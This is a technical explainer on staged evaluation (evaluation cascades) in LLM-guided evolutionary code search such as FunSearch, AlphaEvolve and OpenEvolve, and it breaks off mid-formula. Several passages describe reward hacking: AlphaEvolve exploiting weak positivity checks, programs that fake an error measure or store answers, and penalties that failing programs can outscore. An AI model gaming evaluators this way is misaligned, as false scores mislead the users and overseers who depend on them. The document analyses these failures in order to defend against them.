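# Evaluation cascades in LLM-guided evolutionary program search

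## How evolutionary program search works and why it scores candidates in stages

LLM-guided evolutionary program search finds computer programs by repeated trial and selection. A large language model (LLM) proposes a change to an existing program, an automatic test scores the changed program, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting points for the next changes. The method suits problems where good answers are hard to find but easy for a computer to grade. Researchers have used it to construct mathematical objects, speed up matrix multiplication and schedule jobs in data centres.

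Grading one program can take seconds or many hours. When it takes hours, a search can use an evaluation cascade, which grades programs in stages. Every new program first takes a quick test, and only those that do well take the full test. This can save most of the computation, but it means that most programs are judged only by the quick test, which is weaker than the full one.

### The search loop

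*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) defines these systems by four parts: a task with an evaluator, an archive of programs, one or more LLMs that write changes to the programs, and a procedure that picks which programs feed the next round. The evaluator is code that runs a program and returns its scores. The archive is the stored population of scored programs.

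Two Google DeepMind systems established the approach. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves a single short function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described FunSearch's successor, which evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines.

Online bin packing, one of the FunSearch problems, illustrates the set-up. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. The user writes a fixed skeleton that does the packing and calls one function to set priorities. This function takes the new item and the room left in each bin and returns a priority for every bin. The search rewrites only this function. The evaluator runs the program on a set of test instances and counts the bins it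 uses. An average over the instances gives the program's fitness, the single number the search uses to rank programs.

One turn of the loop then runs as follows.

1. The search samples a parent from the archive, plus a few other programs as examples. FunSearch typically draws two programs. It favours high scores and, among programs with identical scores on every input, shorter code.
2. It builds a prompt from them. AlphaEvolve's prompt contains earlier programs with their scores and the parent to improve. FunSearch prints its two programs in order of score, as versions 0 and 1, followed by an empty version 2.
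3. The model answers. In FunSearch it fills in the empty function. In AlphaEvolve it usually returns an edit, a list of passages to find and the text to put in their place, and the search applies this edit to the parent. The result is a candidate, a program that the search has not yet accepted.
4. The evaluator runs the candidate and returns its scores.
5. The search stores the candidate and its scores in the archive, where later turns can draw on it. FunSearch discards programs that exceed their time or memory limit or produce invalid output.

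FunSearch does not train its model during the search, so any progress is stored only in the archive. A wrong score therefore harms later programs as well as misplacing the current one. A program that scores too high appears in later prompts as an example of what works, and the model writes variations on it.

The archive compares each program with only some of the others. FunSearch divides its population into islands. Each prompt draws on programs from one island, and the new program goes back to that island. Every four hours, the search empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the top program of a surviving island. MAP-Elites, an older algorithm described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), compares even more locally. The user picks some traits, such as the height and weight of a robot design, and the algorithm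 divides the possible combinations into cells. Each cell keeps one design, and a new design competes only with the one in its own cell, so a slow, heavy robot can stay in the archive unless the search finds a faster one of similar height and weight. AlphaEvolve's archive takes ideas from both FunSearch's islands and MAP-Elites.

These local contests are fair only if their scores measure the same thing. Staged scoring can break this, because an average over a selected subset of test items is a different quantity from an average over all of them. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed the effect in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, which studies searches that evolve scaffolds, programs that organise an LLM's calls and tool use on tasks such as answering questions. They took 24 finished runs in which every candidate had a score on all 300 test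 items, and replayed them as if the search had all 300 results for the first ten candidates but only 60 selected results for each later one. Plain averages ranked the candidates about as well as a statistical model that converted the partial results to the full-set scale (rank correlations of 0.865 and 0.862), but they produced a worse archive. With plain averages, the ten programs that looked best fell short of the true top ten by 0.0102 on average, compared with 0.0043 with the conversion.

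### Why evaluation becomes the bottleneck

FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its model, so it needed a fast evaluator that took at most 20 minutes on one CPU per candidate. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, which Novikov and colleagues say makes it "feasible" to use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate, though many of its problems need far less. A million candidates at 20 minutes each would take about 330,000 CPU-hours, and a thousand at 100 hours each would take 100,000 compute-hours. Better models reduce the number of candidates, but users can then run heavier tests on each one, so evaluation remains a large part of the total compute.

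Slow evaluation also delays each new generation, because the model can only build on programs that already have scores. Running the tests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. FunSearch typically ran 150 CPU evaluators for 15 processes that sampled from the model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and gave each candidate a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds. They point out that total CPU time then grows in proportion to the number of model calls.

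*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evolves reinforcement learning algorithms, procedures by which an agent learns from trial and error. Fully scoring one candidate means training an agent three times, for a million steps each, with a different random seed each time. This takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours. The paper estimates that scoring 230 candidates this way would take about 1,330 GPU-hours. Scoring the same number in stages took about 87 GPU-hours.

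If every candidate were scored in full, much of the money would go to programs that are not ancestors of the best one. Pelleriti and colleagues traced the best program in each of 121 runs, each 100 iterations long, back to its starting point. The median chain was four programs deep on competitive programming tasks and six on mathematical ones. Most of the other iterations went to programs outside these chains, though some of those programs may still have served as examples in prompts.

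### Three kinds of early stage

Each stage of a cascade except the last ends with a gate, where a candidate either passes or stops. The last stage is full scoring, which uses the most compute. The threshold for passing a gate can be a score or a rank, and it can change during the search. BiFE, a system that evolves rules for an optimisation solver, finds the elite program that did worst in the full test and uses that program's score on the preliminary test as the threshold. RLDiscover promotes the best candidate of each round until its quota runs out, plus any candidate that beats the current leader on the preliminary test.

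The simplest early stage is a validity check, which tests whether the program parses, runs and returns output of the right form within its limits. The check takes almost no compute, and if it is correct, a program that fails it does not need full scoring. But it doesn't measure quality, so a program that runs without error can pass even if it does the task badly or does some other task.

Other cascades begin with a smaller sample of the same test. *AdaEva* (2026) uses successive halving. Every candidate runs on a few test instances, the search keeps a fixed fraction of the best, and the survivors run on more. The number of instances grows geometrically until the last round covers the full set. Chance can distort the rankings in early rounds. In the replays by Luo and colleagues, when each candidate ran on its own random 60 of the 300 items, the evaluator put pairs with nearly equal full scores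 (within 0.03) in the right order only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

It helps to give all candidates the same items. If candidates a and b each run on k items, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(σa² + σb² − 2σab) / k

where σa² and σb² are the variances of each program's item scores and σab is their covariance, the extent to which both find the same items hard. Relatives in an evolving population tend to find the same items hard, so the last term takes away a good part of the noise. With separately drawn items the term is zero. Sharing a set of informative items, ones that some candidates solve and others fail, raised the 63% to 73%.

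An early stage can also use an easier test, as in AlphaEvolve's cascade of increasingly difficult tests, or a different test altogether, as in BiFE. BiFE's candidates are rules for branching, in which a solver splits a problem into smaller ones by choosing a variable. Full scoring runs the solver on real problems with the candidate rule choosing the variables. The early stage only counts how often the candidate picks the same variable as strong branching, a slow but accurate expert method, in a set of recorded decisions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiFE*, give two reasons why a high count does not guarantee that a rule will do well in full scoring. Strong branching looks only one step ahead, and the recorded decisions come from situations it reached, while a new rule will lead the solver into others.

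Adding more items to an early stage helps if its weakness is a noisy sample, but not if it tests something different from the full evaluation. With ten times as many recorded decisions, the stage would measure agreement with the expert more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure solving speed. RLDiscover's first stage has both weaknesses. It trains with one seed instead of three, which is a smaller sample, and for 50,000 steps instead of a million, which tests how quickly learning starts more than final performance.

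### What stages save and what they can get wrong

For three stages, the expected cost per candidate is

c1 + p1·c2 + p1·p2·c3

where c1, c2 and c3 are the costs of the stages, p1 is the share of candidates that pass the first gate, and p2 is the share of those reaching the second stage that pass its gate. Suppose a validity check takes 0.1 minutes, a sample test 5 minutes and full scoring 60 minutes, and that p1 is 0.7 and p2 is 0.2. The average candidate then costs 0.1 + 3.5 + 8.4 = 12 minutes instead of 60. Throughput, the number of candidates the search can process on a given budget, goes up fivefold. If full scoring reuses the results of the sample test, as Luo and colleagues do in their final selection, c3 covers only the missing items and the saving grows.

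The early stages use a significant share of the compute. RLDiscover fully trains five finalists. These take roughly 29 of its 87 GPU-hours, based on the average of about 5.8 GPU-hours each implied by the estimate for full scoring, and screening takes the rest.

The formula counts computing time but does not account for mistakes such as false rejections, in which a gate stops a candidate that full scoring would have rated highly. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation of their system, since an algorithm that learns slowly at first but well later ranks low after 50,000 steps and never gets the longer training that would reveal its strength. They cannot tell from the search how often this happens, because rejected programs have no full score. Measuring it would require fully scoring some of the rejects.

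A false pass occurs when a gate lets through a candidate that does not do the intended task well, such as a branching rule that imitates the expert closely but solves problems slowly. If a later stage catches it, the false pass has wasted some computing time. That seems to me less harmful than a false rejection, which removes the candidate and every program that might have descended from it.

A false pass at the last stage is worse because no later stage can catch it. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that checked a condition such as positivity only in a discrete approximation, even though the condition had to hold everywhere.

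### Two jobs for one score

How much scoring error a search can tolerate depends on how it uses the scores. During the run, scores determine which programs stay in the archive and which go into prompts. At the end, a score determines which program the user gets. Luo and colleagues argue that these two uses need different precision, and their experiments mostly support this. On two question-answering benchmarks, searches without any feedback improved little, while searches that scored candidates on random parts of the test did nearly as well as those with full scoring. Noisy scores do little harm during the run because the archive holds many possible parents, and choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal programs makes little difference.

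Noise matters more in the final choice than during the search, because the program with the highest of many noisy scores tends to be lucky as well as good. When Luo and colleagues added a round of successive halving after the search, the final program was much better where the search had run without feedback. The gains were smaller and less consistent after partial scoring, and there was little gain after full scoring. Their complete method combines sparse scoring during the search with extra tests for the finalists. It used about half as many test runs as full scoring and reached a higher average in most settings, though with only three runs per setting. RLDiscover similarly uses short training runs to narrow the field and full training to choose among the last five programs.

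Even a full evaluation can be a poor measure of the final program if the search has been optimizing the same score. FunSearch evolved its bin-packing rules on generated instances, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tested them on separate benchmark sets, where they still beat the standard rules. But when Pelleriti and colleagues evolved programs on the public tests of programming contests and rescored them on the private ones, two of the four frameworks they compared had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 after its public score had gone up.

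## AlphaEvolve: tests of increasing difficulty

AlphaEvolve's user writes the evaluator, and in principle the search runs it on every candidate. Novikov and colleagues describe the optional evaluation cascade in three sentences. The user supplies sets of test cases of increasing difficulty, and a candidate moves to the next set only if its results in all earlier stages are "sufficiently promising". A small-scale run comes before the main tests to catch faulty programs early.

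The user can also have a separate LLM call grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as a program's simplicity. The grade can count towards the candidate's scores, or the search can discard candidates that miss a criterion.

The white paper doesn't give the threshold for any stage or specify whether thresholds are fixed scores, ranks or margins below the current best. It gives no pass rates either, so p1 and p2 in the cost formula are unknown. It is also unclear whether the archive keeps candidates whose evaluation stops early. The pseudocode for the main loop adds every candidate to the archive along with its results, but the caption beside it mentions only "promising solutions". If the archive does keep them, it mixes partial scores with full ones.

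The experiments don't measure the effect of removing only the cascade. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, removing one component at a time and comparing the results across the compute budget. On matrix multiplication, they removed the evolutionary archive, the problem-specific context in the prompts, the instructions that the model writes for itself, the evolution of whole files and the larger language model. On a sphere-packing problem, they removed only the archive and the context. Every removal made the results worse. The appendices add mathematical results and evolved code but no data on the cascade's stages.

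### The matrix-multiplication evaluator

The white paper mentions the cascade for only one application, the search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 when applied recursively. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

Methods of this type compute R products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the R products. If u, v and w are the weights, the method is correct for all matrices when

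u1(x)·v1(y)·w1(z) + … + uR(x)·vR(y)·wR(z) = T(x, y, z)

for every x, y and z. Here x is an entry of the first matrix, y an entry of the second and z an entry of the answer. T(x, y, z) is 1 if the product of x and y belongs in z, and 0 otherwise. T is a tensor, in this case a three-dimensional table of numbers. The sum on the left is a decomposition of T, and its rank is R, the number of multiplications. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 choices for each of x, y and z, which makes 4,096 equations.

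Each candidate in AlphaEvolve is a program that searches for the weights by numerical optimization. The program starts from random weights, measures how far the sum is from T, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. The evaluator runs the program on several matrix sizes with multiple random seeds, because some starting points lead to better solutions than others. For each size, it records the lowest rank the program reached and the share of seeds that reached it.

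The share of seeds is useful because ranks are whole numbers and rarely improve. If two programs both reach rank 49 on 4×4 matrices, one from 2% of its seeds and the other from 20%, the second is probably the better starting point for the next change, but rank alone would score them equally. The paper doesn't give the formula for combining the two numbers or for adding up the results for different sizes.

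Numerical optimization typically ends with weights such as 0.4998, which solve the equations only approximately. The evaluator therefore rounds every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer, and the model is prompted to write programs whose solutions come close to such values. After rounding, each term of the sum is a multiple of 1/8, which a computer can represent exactly, so the equations can be checked without a tolerance. Some tensors can be approximated with arbitrarily small error using fewer terms than any exact decomposition, so an evaluator with a tolerance could reward programs for finding these approximations.

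Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. It matched the best known rank on 38, beat it on 14 and fell short on 2, and every decomposition was exact.

### What an exact last check can and cannot prevent

The candidate's own measure of error would be a poor substitute for the exact check, because that measure is part of the code that evolves. The program that found the 48-multiplication method adds random noise to T, sometimes replaces weights with random values while it computes the error, and penalises weights that are far from integers and half-integers. These changes came about over 15 rounds of mutation and presumably helped. But mutation could also produce an error measure that always returns zero, even when the candidate fails the equations.

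The exact check rejects a wrong method even if a weak early stage passes it. If the early stage tests only small matrices, for example, it may pass a program that is useless on large ones. The program then finds no good decomposition in the later stages, and the search loses some computing time. The last stage also measures quality exactly, since the rank is a count of terms, whereas BiFE's last stage can only estimate quality from a sample of problems.

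False rejections remain possible. The paper doesn't explain how the stages divide up the seeds and sizes, but suppose that the first stage runs k seeds and that a program reaches a record rank from a share q of all starting points. The chance that the stage misses the record is

(1 − q)^k

If q, the chance that a single seed reaches the record, is 1%, a stage with 20 seeds misses the record 82% of the time. A stage with 1,000 seeds, a number the appendix mentions for runs on larger matrices, almost never misses it. If the program's other seeds give ordinary results, the first stage may well reject the program, and a check at the end cannot recover it.

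An exact check also verifies only the decomposition, not the program that produced it. A candidate could store the 49-multiplication solution and return it for every seed, which would earn rank 49 with a share of 100%. The decomposition would be correct, but the program would be a poor parent in a search for a 48-multiplication solution. This is a limited problem here because the user wants the decomposition and can discard the program.

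AlphaEvolve's record for the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, has the same kind of protection. The record in 11 dimensions consists of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The proof requires only that the smallest distance between two points is larger than the largest distance from a point to the origin. The squares of these distances are whole numbers, so a computer can compare them without rounding. The positivity checks that AlphaEvolve exploited in later work by Georgiev and colleagues had no such guarantee.

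Engineering problems often have weaker checks. When AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a routine at the core of many language models, the evaluator compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs. Random tests can miss errors that appear only on rare inputs, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. For job scheduling in Google's data centres, the search scored rules in a simulator based on past workloads. The team then tested the final rule on recent workloads the search had not used, and measured its effect again after deployment. These later checks could catch problems in the final program, but they could not correct scores that the search had already used to choose parents.

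### Google Cloud's three gates

AlphaEvolve is now a commercial service. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reported in July that any Google Cloud customer could use it, with the evaluator running on the customer's own machines. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service supplies the language models, the archive, the prompt sampler and the logic that connects them, but the user has to design and build the evaluator. The user therefore also has to build any cascade, and the documentation can only give advice on it.

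Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the evaluator into three gates.

1. Validation looks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's core logic.
2. Verification runs the program in an isolated environment and applies unit tests and functional tests, which check whether it behaves correctly.
3. Evaluation measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed or memory use.

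If a candidate fails validation, the evaluator skips the other two gates and returns performance scores of zero and a flat penalty such as −1e12 (minus one trillion). Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* describes the same gates with smaller penalties, −10,000 or −100,000, and adds that AlphaEvolve ignores programs that receive such a score for failing validation. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends a time limit of 30 minutes or less and a score of −100,000 for programs that exceed it. It also calls for a severe penalty for programs that contain functions such as `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code.

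The cascade in the white paper tests candidates on increasingly difficult cases of the same task, while these gates test safety, correctness and performance separately. Validation and verification don't estimate performance, so they can't reject a fast program by underestimating its speed. They reject a good candidate only if a check is faulty or too strict, for example if a ban on certain functions also excludes harmless code.

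The performance scores of zero could cause problems in a search with several metrics. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* explains that the archive then keeps the best program for each metric. AlphaEvolve always maximises, so users have to negate quantities they want to reduce. A program that takes 120 milliseconds scores −120, and a zero beats every real program. The archive could therefore keep an invalid program as the fastest, unless the service removes it because of the penalty in its other score. Returning the penalty for every metric would be safer.

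Validation and verification save work on broken programs, but correct candidates still have to go through the slow performance test. For slow tests, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends an evaluation cascade by name, with full evaluation only for promising candidates. It gives no threshold for "promising", so the user has to find one. It also advises keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes. According to Google Cloud's API reference, the service by default runs for up to 24 hours and handles one candidate at a time, enough for at most 144 ten-minute evaluations. The highest settings allow 30 candidates at once for seven days, or about 30,000 evaluations.

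### Partial credit for failed tests

Google Cloud's architecture page recommends that, at the verification gate, the evaluator count the share of tests a program passes towards an overall penalty score instead of giving a plain pass or fail. In an example from Google Cloud's page on implementation patterns, a program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8 and not `None`, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs that score `None`. The same page recommends soft penalties even for hard requirements, with sizes that depend on how close the program comes to meeting them.

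Partial credit can help a great deal when most candidates fail, because pass-or-fail scoring would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A sorting program that fails only on empty lists may be one line away from correct, and it is a better parent than one that sorts nothing. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* says that coarse scores in general leave many candidates tied and stall the selection of parents.

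But partial credit can also lead the search to keep incorrect programs, and in circle packing a tiny error is enough to beat the record. One AlphaEvolve result in the white paper fits 26 circles into a unit square with radii that add up to 2.635, compared with 2.634 for the previous best packing. Enlarging every circle in the old packing by 0.1% would raise the sum to about 2.6366, above the new record. Circles that used to touch would then overlap, but typically by only about 0.0002. A penalty based on closeness to a valid packing would be tiny unless the user gave it a very large weight.

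Google's tutorial *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* uses this problem. If circles overlap or leave the square, the evaluator returns minus infinity, and the final ranking skips the program. The evaluator also returns a message explaining the mistake, which goes back to the model. This can help the model repair the program without rewarding an invalid packing. However, Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about such messages. Its architecture page states that failure details go into later prompts, while its page on implementation patterns states that AlphaEvolve does not use the logs of failed validations as a search signal.

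The advice on correctness conflicts more directly. Google Cloud's page on optimization targets advises keeping correctness "as a hard gate, not part of the reward function". It says a wrong program should get a failure score however fast it is, and describes this as the main defence against programs that game the metric. The architecture page recommends partial credit, but it also limits performance tests to programs already found to be correct.

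The two pieces of advice are compatible if partial credit ranks failing programs only against each other. One way to do this is to set

fitness = S, if the program passes every test
fitness = −L − w·f, if it fails a share f of the tests

where S is the performance score, w is a positive weight and −L is lower than any score a correct program can get. With L = 100,000 and w = 10,000, a program that passes four of five tests gets −102,000 and one that passes none gets −110,000. The search can see which is closer to working, and both stay below every correct program. The plain 0.8 from the documentation doesn't guarantee this. If correct programs score −120 for their running time, a program with 0.8 comes out ahead of them. That example makes sense when passing tests is itself the goal and 1.0 is the best possible score.

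Google Cloud's advice on scoring includes a similar safeguard for secondary scores. In a search for a program that plays a game, the evaluator can add the share of points won to the number of matches won, with a weight below 1 so that one more win always counts for more than any gain in points. However, on its page about multiple objectives, Google Cloud warns that separate scores for five benchmarks can lead to overfitting on some of them. It reports that passing on only the sum generalised better to unseen benchmarks.

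It is unclear whether AlphaEvolve keeps a failing program in the search after it receives a very low score. The page on implementation patterns states that AlphaEvolve ignores programs that fail validation with a score of −10,000 or −100,000, but it also recommends these values as penalties at the verification gate. Google Cloud's API reference states that a program becomes a possible parent once its scores are in the archive, and mentions no cut-off. If AlphaEvolve does ignore such scores, graded penalties in this range cannot guide the search.

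### Whether large penalties prevent reward hacking

Google Cloud's page about implementation patterns describes penalties as a protection against reward hacking. The user subtracts verification failures from the fitness, and a score of −10,000 or −100,000 is supposed to be an effective deterrent. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, however, lists penalties among the risks, because when the fitness is a score minus a weighted penalty, AlphaEvolve may discover that ignoring a constraint gives a higher total. The page recommends a much larger weight and, if the behaviour continues, a statement in the problem description that solutions which break the constraint are invalid whatever their score.

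Some arithmetic shows how large the weight has to be. Suppose the fitness is S − w·f, where f is again the share of failed tests. A failing program with performance score Sb then beats a correct one with score Sa whenever

Sb − Sa > w·f

For example, a correct program might score 40 while a faulty one scores 100 because it skips a difficult case. With five tests, one failure makes f 0.2. If w is 100, the faulty program ends up with 80 and still ranks higher. The correct program ranks higher only if w is more than 300. With 1,000 tests, one failure makes f only 0.001, and w has to be more than 60,000. Adding tests weakens the penalty for failing any one of them unless the user also raises w.

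A large enough penalty works if the performance score has an upper limit. Without one, a failing program's score can exceed any fixed penalty. Google Cloud's page on reward hacking mentions floating-point edge cases as one way to get an artificially high score, and a faulty speed measurement of 1e15 would outweigh even a penalty of 1e12. A hard gate avoids this problem because it never adds a failing program's performance to its fitness. On this point, keeping correctness out of the reward looks like better advice than penalising failures heavily.

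Neither a penalty nor a hard gate catches a program that passes every test without doing the task. The page on reward hacking suggests running the evolved function twice on the same input to see whether the output changes, and checking the running time, since a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer. It also recommends keeping the scoring code in a file that the LLM cannot see and testing the winners on held-out data after the experiment.

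## OpenEvolve: stage functions and score thresholds

OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve. Its author announced it in May 2025 in a community article, Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025), shortly after Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve. The AlphaEvolve white paper doesn't explain how thresholds work or what happens to candidates that stop early. OpenEvolve's code must specify both, and the same rules apply to searches that run on it, such as CacheCraft.

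OpenEvolve stores up to 1,000 programs on five islands by default, according to its *CLAUDE.md*, a guide to the code for AI coding assistants. Each island has its own MAP-Elites grid. The grid's built-in traits are code length and structural diversity, and users can add others. OpenEvolve also keeps a list of 100 elite programs and a record of the best program across all islands.

### What the user writes

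The evaluator is a Python file with an `evaluate` function, which takes the path to a candidate's code and returns one or more named metrics. For a cascade, the user adds `evaluate_stage1`, `evaluate_stage2` and, if needed, `evaluate_stage3`. According to OpenEvolve's guide, the first is for syntax and basic correctness, the second for basic performance tests and the third for the comprehensive evaluation. But the user decides what each function does, and OpenEvolve doesn't check that stage one is quick or that it resembles the full test.

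The rest is configuration. With the default values as of late 2025, the relevant settings are

```yaml
evaluator:
  timeout: 300
  parallel_evaluations: 4
  cascade_evaluation: true
  cascade_thresholds: [0.5, 0.75, 0.9]
```

The first threshold applies after stage one and the second after stage two. The third has no effect, because no stage follows stage three.

These thresholds are fixed scores, so they make sense only if the metrics run from 0 to 1. If the score is the speedup over the original program, the original scores 1.0, and a candidate that runs 20% slower still scores about 0.83 and passes both thresholds. If the score is a negated running time, no candidate reaches 0.5 and the full test never runs. The user has to change either the scale or the thresholds, and nothing in the configuration file forces them to notice the mismatch.

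A fixed threshold also filters out fewer candidates as the search improves. A gate at 0.5 may stop most candidates early on, but once the typical parent scores 0.9, it will stop few besides broken programs. BiFE and RLDiscover avoid this by tying their thresholds to the current elite programs or leader. An OpenEvolve user can get a similar effect by stopping at a checkpoint, raising the thresholds and resuming.

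OpenEvolve's package page lists the cascade among its tips for saving money, just after a list of language model prices, which range from about $0.01 to $0.60 per iteration. Rejecting a candidate at stage one saves evaluation time but doesn't reduce the cost of the model call, because the model has already written the candidate by then. If 1,000 candidates each use the full 300 seconds and four run at once, evaluation takes about 21 hours. A cascade can shorten that considerably, but it is hardly worth adding for a test that takes two seconds.

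Published experiments with OpenEvolve provide little evidence of how much the cascade contributes. Dria's *towards open evolutionary agents* describes runs on 30 tasks from AlgoTune, a benchmark that scores programs by their speedup. The cascade's three stages were quick validation, performance testing and full evaluation. The 28 experiments are grouped into baselines, temperature, parameter tuning, model comparisons and longer runs, and no group is devoted to comparing the cascade with full scoring.

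### Which number the gate compares

A stage can return several metrics, but the gate uses only one number. As of late 2025, `evaluator.py`, the file that runs the cascade, uses the metric called `combined_score` if the stage returns one. Otherwise it averages all the numeric metrics except `error`. The candidate passes if that number is at least the threshold.

The search computes fitness in almost the same way. According to OpenEvolve's guide, fitness is `combined_score` if the evaluator returns it, and otherwise the average of all metrics except those used as traits for the MAP-Elites grid. The gate's average includes the traits, which can disable the gate. According to the package page, users should return traits as raw values, such as memory use in megabytes. If a candidate gets 0.1 for accuracy and uses 250 megabytes, its fitness is 0.1, but its average at the gate is about 125, which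 passes any threshold between 0 and 1.

Even without such traits, a stage that returns `runs: 1.0` and `accuracy: 0.0` averages 0.5, which equals the default threshold, so a program that runs but gets everything wrong passes the first threshold. Returning `combined_score` from every stage avoids both problems.

In OpenEvolve, once there is a `combined_score`, the other metrics don't affect fitness, although they can still serve as traits. In Google's commercial AlphaEvolve service, every metric the evaluator returns shapes the search, according to Google Cloud, which recommends using three to five. With more, almost every program does well enough on some metric that no other program beats it on all of them, and the search loses direction.

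### When a stage is missing, crashes or times out

The cascade is on by default, but many evaluators contain only `evaluate`. If `evaluate_stage1` is missing, OpenEvolve calls `evaluate` and scores every candidate in full. This is safe, but a user who set thresholds may wrongly believe they are being applied. OpenEvolve now logs a warning when it loads an evaluator without `evaluate_stage1`.

A missing second stage is more serious. The cascade then ends after stage one, and a candidate that passes the first threshold keeps its stage-one metrics. OpenEvolve doesn't fall back on `evaluate` or skip ahead to `evaluate_stage3`. If a user writes a quick `evaluate_stage1` and leaves the full test in `evaluate`, the search never runs the full test. The usual fix is to add a second stage that just calls `evaluate`. Similarly, if there are three stages but only one threshold, the cascade stops after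 stage two.

The time limit applies to each stage separately, so with the default setting a candidate can take up to 15 minutes in a three-stage cascade. If stage one crashes, OpenEvolve records zeros for `stage1_passed` and `error`, and the candidate's fitness is zero. If stage one times out, the result also contains `timeout`, set to true. Python treats true as 1, so the three values would average 0.33 unless the averaging code skips Booleans. An author can avoid depending on this detail by giving the program a shorter time limit inside the stage function and returning a failure score when it runs out.

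Zero is a poor failure score if real programs can have negative scores, as in the Google Cloud examples discussed earlier.

If a later stage crashes or times out, however, OpenEvolve keeps the metrics from the earlier stages, adds `stage2_passed: 0` or `stage3_passed: 0`, and returns the result. The earlier `combined_score` becomes the candidate's fitness, so a program that does well on small inputs and crashes on large ones keeps its score for the small ones.

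If no stage fails, OpenEvolve merges the metrics. It keeps metrics with different names, and when two stages use the same name, the later value replaces the earlier one. This works well if every stage calls its main result `combined_score`. If the last stage calls it `full_score` instead, the `combined_score` from the previous stage remains after the merge and determines fitness, so the most resource-intensive test does not affect the ranking.

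### Two candidates, step by step

The package page uses function minimization as an example. The search starts from a program that tries random points to find the lowest value of a mathematical function, and ends with simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local minimum. Suppose an author tests such programs in three stages: one run on an easy function, five runs on the same function, and ten runs on each of six harder functions. Each stage returns a `combined_score` between 0 and 1, and the thresholds are the defaults. The scores below are invented.

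| Step | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| First gate, 0.5 | stops | passes |
| Stage two | does not run | 0.78 |
| Second gate, 0.75 | – | passes |
| Stage three | does not run | 0.64 |
| Fitness in the archive | 0.42 | 0.64 |

Candidate A fails the first gate, but OpenEvolve doesn't discard it. The cascade returns the stage-one metrics, and the search offers A to the archive as a program with a fitness of 0.42. The ordinary rules for islands and cells then determine whether it stays. The gate only determines how much testing a candidate gets, so A can still become a parent if it stays in the archive.

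Keeping A has some benefit. In an early generation, a program that scores 0.42 may be among the better ones and worth improving. OpenEvolve can also include messages from the evaluator, such as error output, in the next prompt. If A failed because of a simple mistake, the model can then correct it.

Candidate B passes both gates. Each merge replaces its old `combined_score` with the new one, so its fitness is 0.64, the result of the full test. Its score was higher after stages one and two, which used an easy function. In a cascade whose tests get harder, most good programs' scores will fall this way.

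### Early and full scores in one archive

In the same example search, candidate C scores 0.90 in stage one and 0.74 in stage two, just below the second threshold. Candidate D scores 0.85 in stage one and 0.80 in stage two, so it reaches stage three, where it crashes on the harder functions. The archive ranks the four candidates as follows.

| Candidate | What happened | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| D | crashed in stage three | 0.80 |
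| C | stopped at the second gate | 0.74 |
| B | completed all stages | 0.64 |
| A | stopped at the first gate | 0.42 |

B ranks third even though it is the only program that completed the full test. It also did better than C in stage two, the hardest test that both were run on. C ranks above B because the full test lowered B's score and C was never run on it.

Such errors are limited because a candidate that stops at a gate with threshold t has a score below t, so it can outrank only fully tested programs that also score below t. With the default second gate, candidates like C can't outrank a program with a full score of 0.75 or more. On a difficult benchmark where the best full score is 0.3, they could outrank any program. The limit holds only if the gate and the search use the same number, which is another reason to return a `combined_score`.

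No such limit applies to candidates like D. A program that gets 1.0 in an early stage and then crashes or times out keeps the 1.0, and no fully tested program can score higher. OpenEvolve might report it as the best program of the run. Such a program can arise without deliberate cheating. For example, an algorithm whose running time grows very quickly with input size may be perfect on small inputs, and its descendants will probably have the same weakness.

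These errors affect later generations. Since related programs often have similar length and structure, C may well land in the cell of its fully tested parent and displace it. OpenEvolve's prompts show three top programs by default, and C or D could be one of them. Migration, which moves 10% of an island's programs after every 50 generations, can spread C or D to other islands. If the user has turned on early stopping, an unbeatable false score could also end the run, because the best score would stop improving.

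How much this matters depends on how much the early test differs from the full one. In the replays by Luo and colleagues, mixed scores harmed the archive even though all the items came from the same test. A deliberately easier early test, like the one above, adds a systematic difference.

### What the author of an evaluator can do

The simplest fix is to give each stage its own range of scores. If s1, s2 and s3 are the stage results between 0 and 1, the stages can return

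stage one: combined_score = s1
stage two: combined_score = 1 + s2
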